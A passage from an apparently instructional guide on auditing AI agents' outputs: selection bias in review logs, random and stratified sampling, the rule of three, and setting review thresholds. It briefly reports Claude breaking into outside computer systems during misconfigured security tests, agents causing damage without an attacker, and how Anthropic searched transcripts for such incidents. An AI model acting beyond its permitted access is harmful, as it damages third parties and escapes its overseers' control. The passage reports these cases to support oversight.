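After an incident, naming a trigger that would have prevented it is much easier than estimating how many harmless outputs the same trigger would have stopped. Moonwell could have required a second engineer to review every change from the programmer who submitted the faulty code. But Protos reports that this programmer's public profile showed more than 1,000 code changes in a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken at least 167 hours, or about four weeks of one engineer's time. A test that rejected implausible prices would have caught the same error in seconds.

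Longer lists of incidents can't give an error rate on their own either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, so it has an interest in the subject. Tests of Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, counted both the harmless actions it blocked and the dangerous ones it missed.

An incident does show the size of the loss, which is one part of the cost rule. Suppose an expert review of a pricing change costs $100 and catches 60% of errors like Moonwell's. Ignoring false alarms, the review is worthwhile if more than about one change in 10,700 contains such an error, but the incident can't show whether the rate is that high.

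The known cases also probably overrepresent errors that outsiders can see. An opposing law firm had a strong motive to check Sullivan & Cromwell's citations, and an academic knew the literature that Deloitte claimed to cite in its report. An invented reference in an internal memo has no such readers.

### Why review logs hide missed errors

An organisation's log of reviewed outputs has a different bias, because it covers only the outputs that triggers flagged. Suppose its AI models produce 10,000 outputs in a month, the triggers flag 500, and reviewers find that 50 of those are wrong. The log shows an error rate of 10% among flagged outputs, but it would look the same whether the other 9,500 contained no errors or 900.

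The 10% error rate in the log reflects selection bias, because the triggers picked outputs that seemed likely to be wrong. The rate shouldn't be applied to all outputs, but the outputs that the triggers didn't pick shouldn't be assumed correct either.

The log can look better even when reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose the organisation narrows its triggers so that they now flag 200 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. The share of flags that are justified doubles from 10% to 20%, and reviewers have less to do. But 10 errors that they used to catch now go out unreviewed.

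A complaint log undercounts errors, especially those that benefit the person who receives them. If the wholesaler's agent pays Harlow Packaging $100 too little, somebody at Harlow will probably phone, but perhaps nobody will if it pays $100 too much.

### Estimating missed errors from a random sample

To fill the gap, the organisation can audit unflagged outputs at random. Suppose it checks 400 of the 9,500 and finds that 4 are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the rest are similar, the number of missed errors is

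$$9{,}500 \times \frac{4}{400} = 95.$$

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 145 | 9,855 | 10,000 |

The triggers caught 50 of about 145 errors, or roughly a third. Nobody could have known from the review log alone that the other two thirds existed.

An estimate based on four errors is imprecise. With 95% confidence, the error rate among unflagged outputs lies between about 0.27% and 2.5%, which means 26 to 241 missed errors. The triggers may therefore have caught anywhere from 17% to 66% of all errors. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much auditing. If the organisation audited 1,600 outputs and found 16 errors, the estimate would still be 95 missed errors, but the range would narrow to roughly 55 to 155.

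The estimate also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor and the ordinary reviewers each catch only 60%, the 4 errors in the sample imply about 158 missed errors, not 95. The flagged outputs would have contained about 83 errors, including 33 that the reviewers overlooked and the 50 they found. The triggers would still have selected about a third of all errors, but the organisation would have stopped only a fifth. An audit should therefore be more thorough than routine review and include some flagged outputs that a reviewer approved.

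Lijo recommends a blind audit once everyone involved has finished their work. The auditor doesn't know which outputs a trigger flagged or a reviewer approved, so they can't go easy on those already checked. Lijo defines a defect as anything the person who commissioned the work would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. The organisation should settle that definition before the audit, or an auditor might excuse an awkward error after finding it.

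The calculation holds only if the sample is random. It fails if a manager picks 400 outputs that look interesting or takes the first 400 of the month. It also fails if an auditor skips files that are hard to check, since those may contain more errors.

### The rule of three

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ audited outputs with no errors, as with the checked cases used to measure novelty. For the 0.85% limit in Lijo's example, that is about 352 error-free drafts.

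The wholesaler needs about 2,250 clean audits to show that its rate of $5,000 errors is below the 0.13% limit. The company handles that many invoices in six working days, but auditing them would take a clerk 150 hours at four minutes each. If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, the company needs 3,750 clean audits.

Even a good agent can fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 1,500, half the limit, the chance of 2,250 clean audits is only 22%. At one in 10,000, it is 80%. An audit that finds errors can still show a rate below 0.13%, but it takes about 3,560 audits with one error and about 4,700 with two.

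The company should choose the sample size before it starts. If it restarts the count whenever an error appears, it will eventually get 2,250 clean audits in a row even from an agent that is too unreliable. The company can legitimately restart if it has corrected the cause of the error, because it is then testing a different system.

### Heavier sampling of high-stakes work

A simple random sample contains few of the outputs where errors cost the most. Suppose an error would cost $5,000 on 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and $20 on the other 9,000. A random sample of 400 would include about 21 of the 500 high-cost outputs. If 2% of those 500 are wrong, there is a 65% chance that the sample contains none of those errors.

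The organisation could audit 200 outputs from each group instead, with results like these:

| Cost of an error | Outputs | Audited | Wrong in the sample | Estimated errors | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 500 | 200 | 4 | 10 | $50,000 |
| $20 | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 90 | $1,800 |

Applying each group's error rate only to that group gives an estimated total of 100 errors. Pooling the samples would give 6 errors in 400, or 1.5%, and a total of about 143. That total is too high because the audit, by design, oversampled the group with the higher error rate.

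With 2 errors in 200 sampled outputs, the cheap group could plausibly contain 11 to 321 errors, but even 321 would cost only $6,420. The expensive group could contain 4 to about 22 errors, which would cost $20,000 to about $110,000, so the next audit should take even more of its sample from that group. It should still include some cheap outputs, in case their errors cost more than the organisation thinks.

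### Errors too rare for a random sample

Random audits can't measure the rarest and most serious failures. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. The first search had the same weakness as a review trigger, because it could find incidents only in the transcripts it selected.

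Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

A random sample would almost certainly have missed all four incidents. If each took up one transcript, a sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. A targeted search was the right choice, but it leaves open whether the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside contain other incidents. Finding all four known incidents is only a modest test of that stage, because a filter that catches half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. A random audit of the transcripts set aside wouldn't settle the question either, since finding no incidents in 3,000 of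 them would show only that fewer than about 470,000 of the others contained one.

When failures are this rare, an organisation has to limit what the agent can do, because it can't rely on measuring the error rate and then deciding whether to review. If the test computers had really been offline, Claude couldn't have reached anyone else's systems, and nobody would have needed to search for break-ins.

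### Repeat audits after a change

Audit results apply to the system that produced the sampled outputs. If the wholesaler changes its agent's model, prompt or tools, or starts dealing with a new kind of supplier, the 2,250 clean audits are evidence about the old setup. Even two models from the same family can differ sharply, as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did in how readily they escalated.

The company can learn something about the new model before repeating the full audit. Suppose the old model had an error rate of 1%. The company could audit the new model's first 100 outputs and go back to full review if at least four are wrong. If the error rate has risen to 5%, this rule would detect the change 74% of the time. If the rate is still 1%, the rule would cause a false alarm only about 2% of the time. A sample of 100 is too small to reveal a slight increase in errors, so the company should keep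 sampling after that. Regular audits also cover unannounced changes, such as a vendor updating a model or criminals inventing a new kind of false invoice.

An AI reviewer's instructions may also need updating. Lijo's reviewer skipped most of its checks when its instructions understated the error rate, and a recent audit is the best source for that rate.

### Adjusting thresholds

An audit can also show where a threshold should go, if the organisation samples each confidence range separately. Suppose the wholesaler reviews every invoice scored below 90%, and an error costs $200. It audits 200 of the 1,500 invoices scored between 90% and 95% and finds 8 errors, a rate of 4%. It also audits 200 of the 8,000 invoices with higher scores and finds 1 error, a rate of 0.5%.

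For a clerk who catches 60% of errors, the break-even error rate is 3.3%. The lower group's error rate is above that and the higher group's is well below it, so the company should raise its threshold to 95%. The evidence for doing so is weak, because the lower group's true error rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 7.7%. But the company could gain more than it could lose, because each additional review would save about $5.40 at 7.7% and waste about $1.90 at 1.7%. It can raise the threshold now and use the results of the new reviews to check the decision.

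Lowering a threshold doesn't require a random audit first, because reviewers have already checked the affected outputs. Suppose the clerk found 2 errors in 200 invoices scored between 85% and 90%. Allowing for errors the clerk missed, the error rate is about 1.7%, which is below the break-even point. The company could stop reviewing that group but should include it in later audits, since those invoices will no longer appear in the review log.

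An organisation that changes its rules only after incidents will keep adding triggers, because incidents don't show which triggers are unnecessary. Audits and review results can justify removing a trigger, which gives reviewers more time for the outputs where they find errors.
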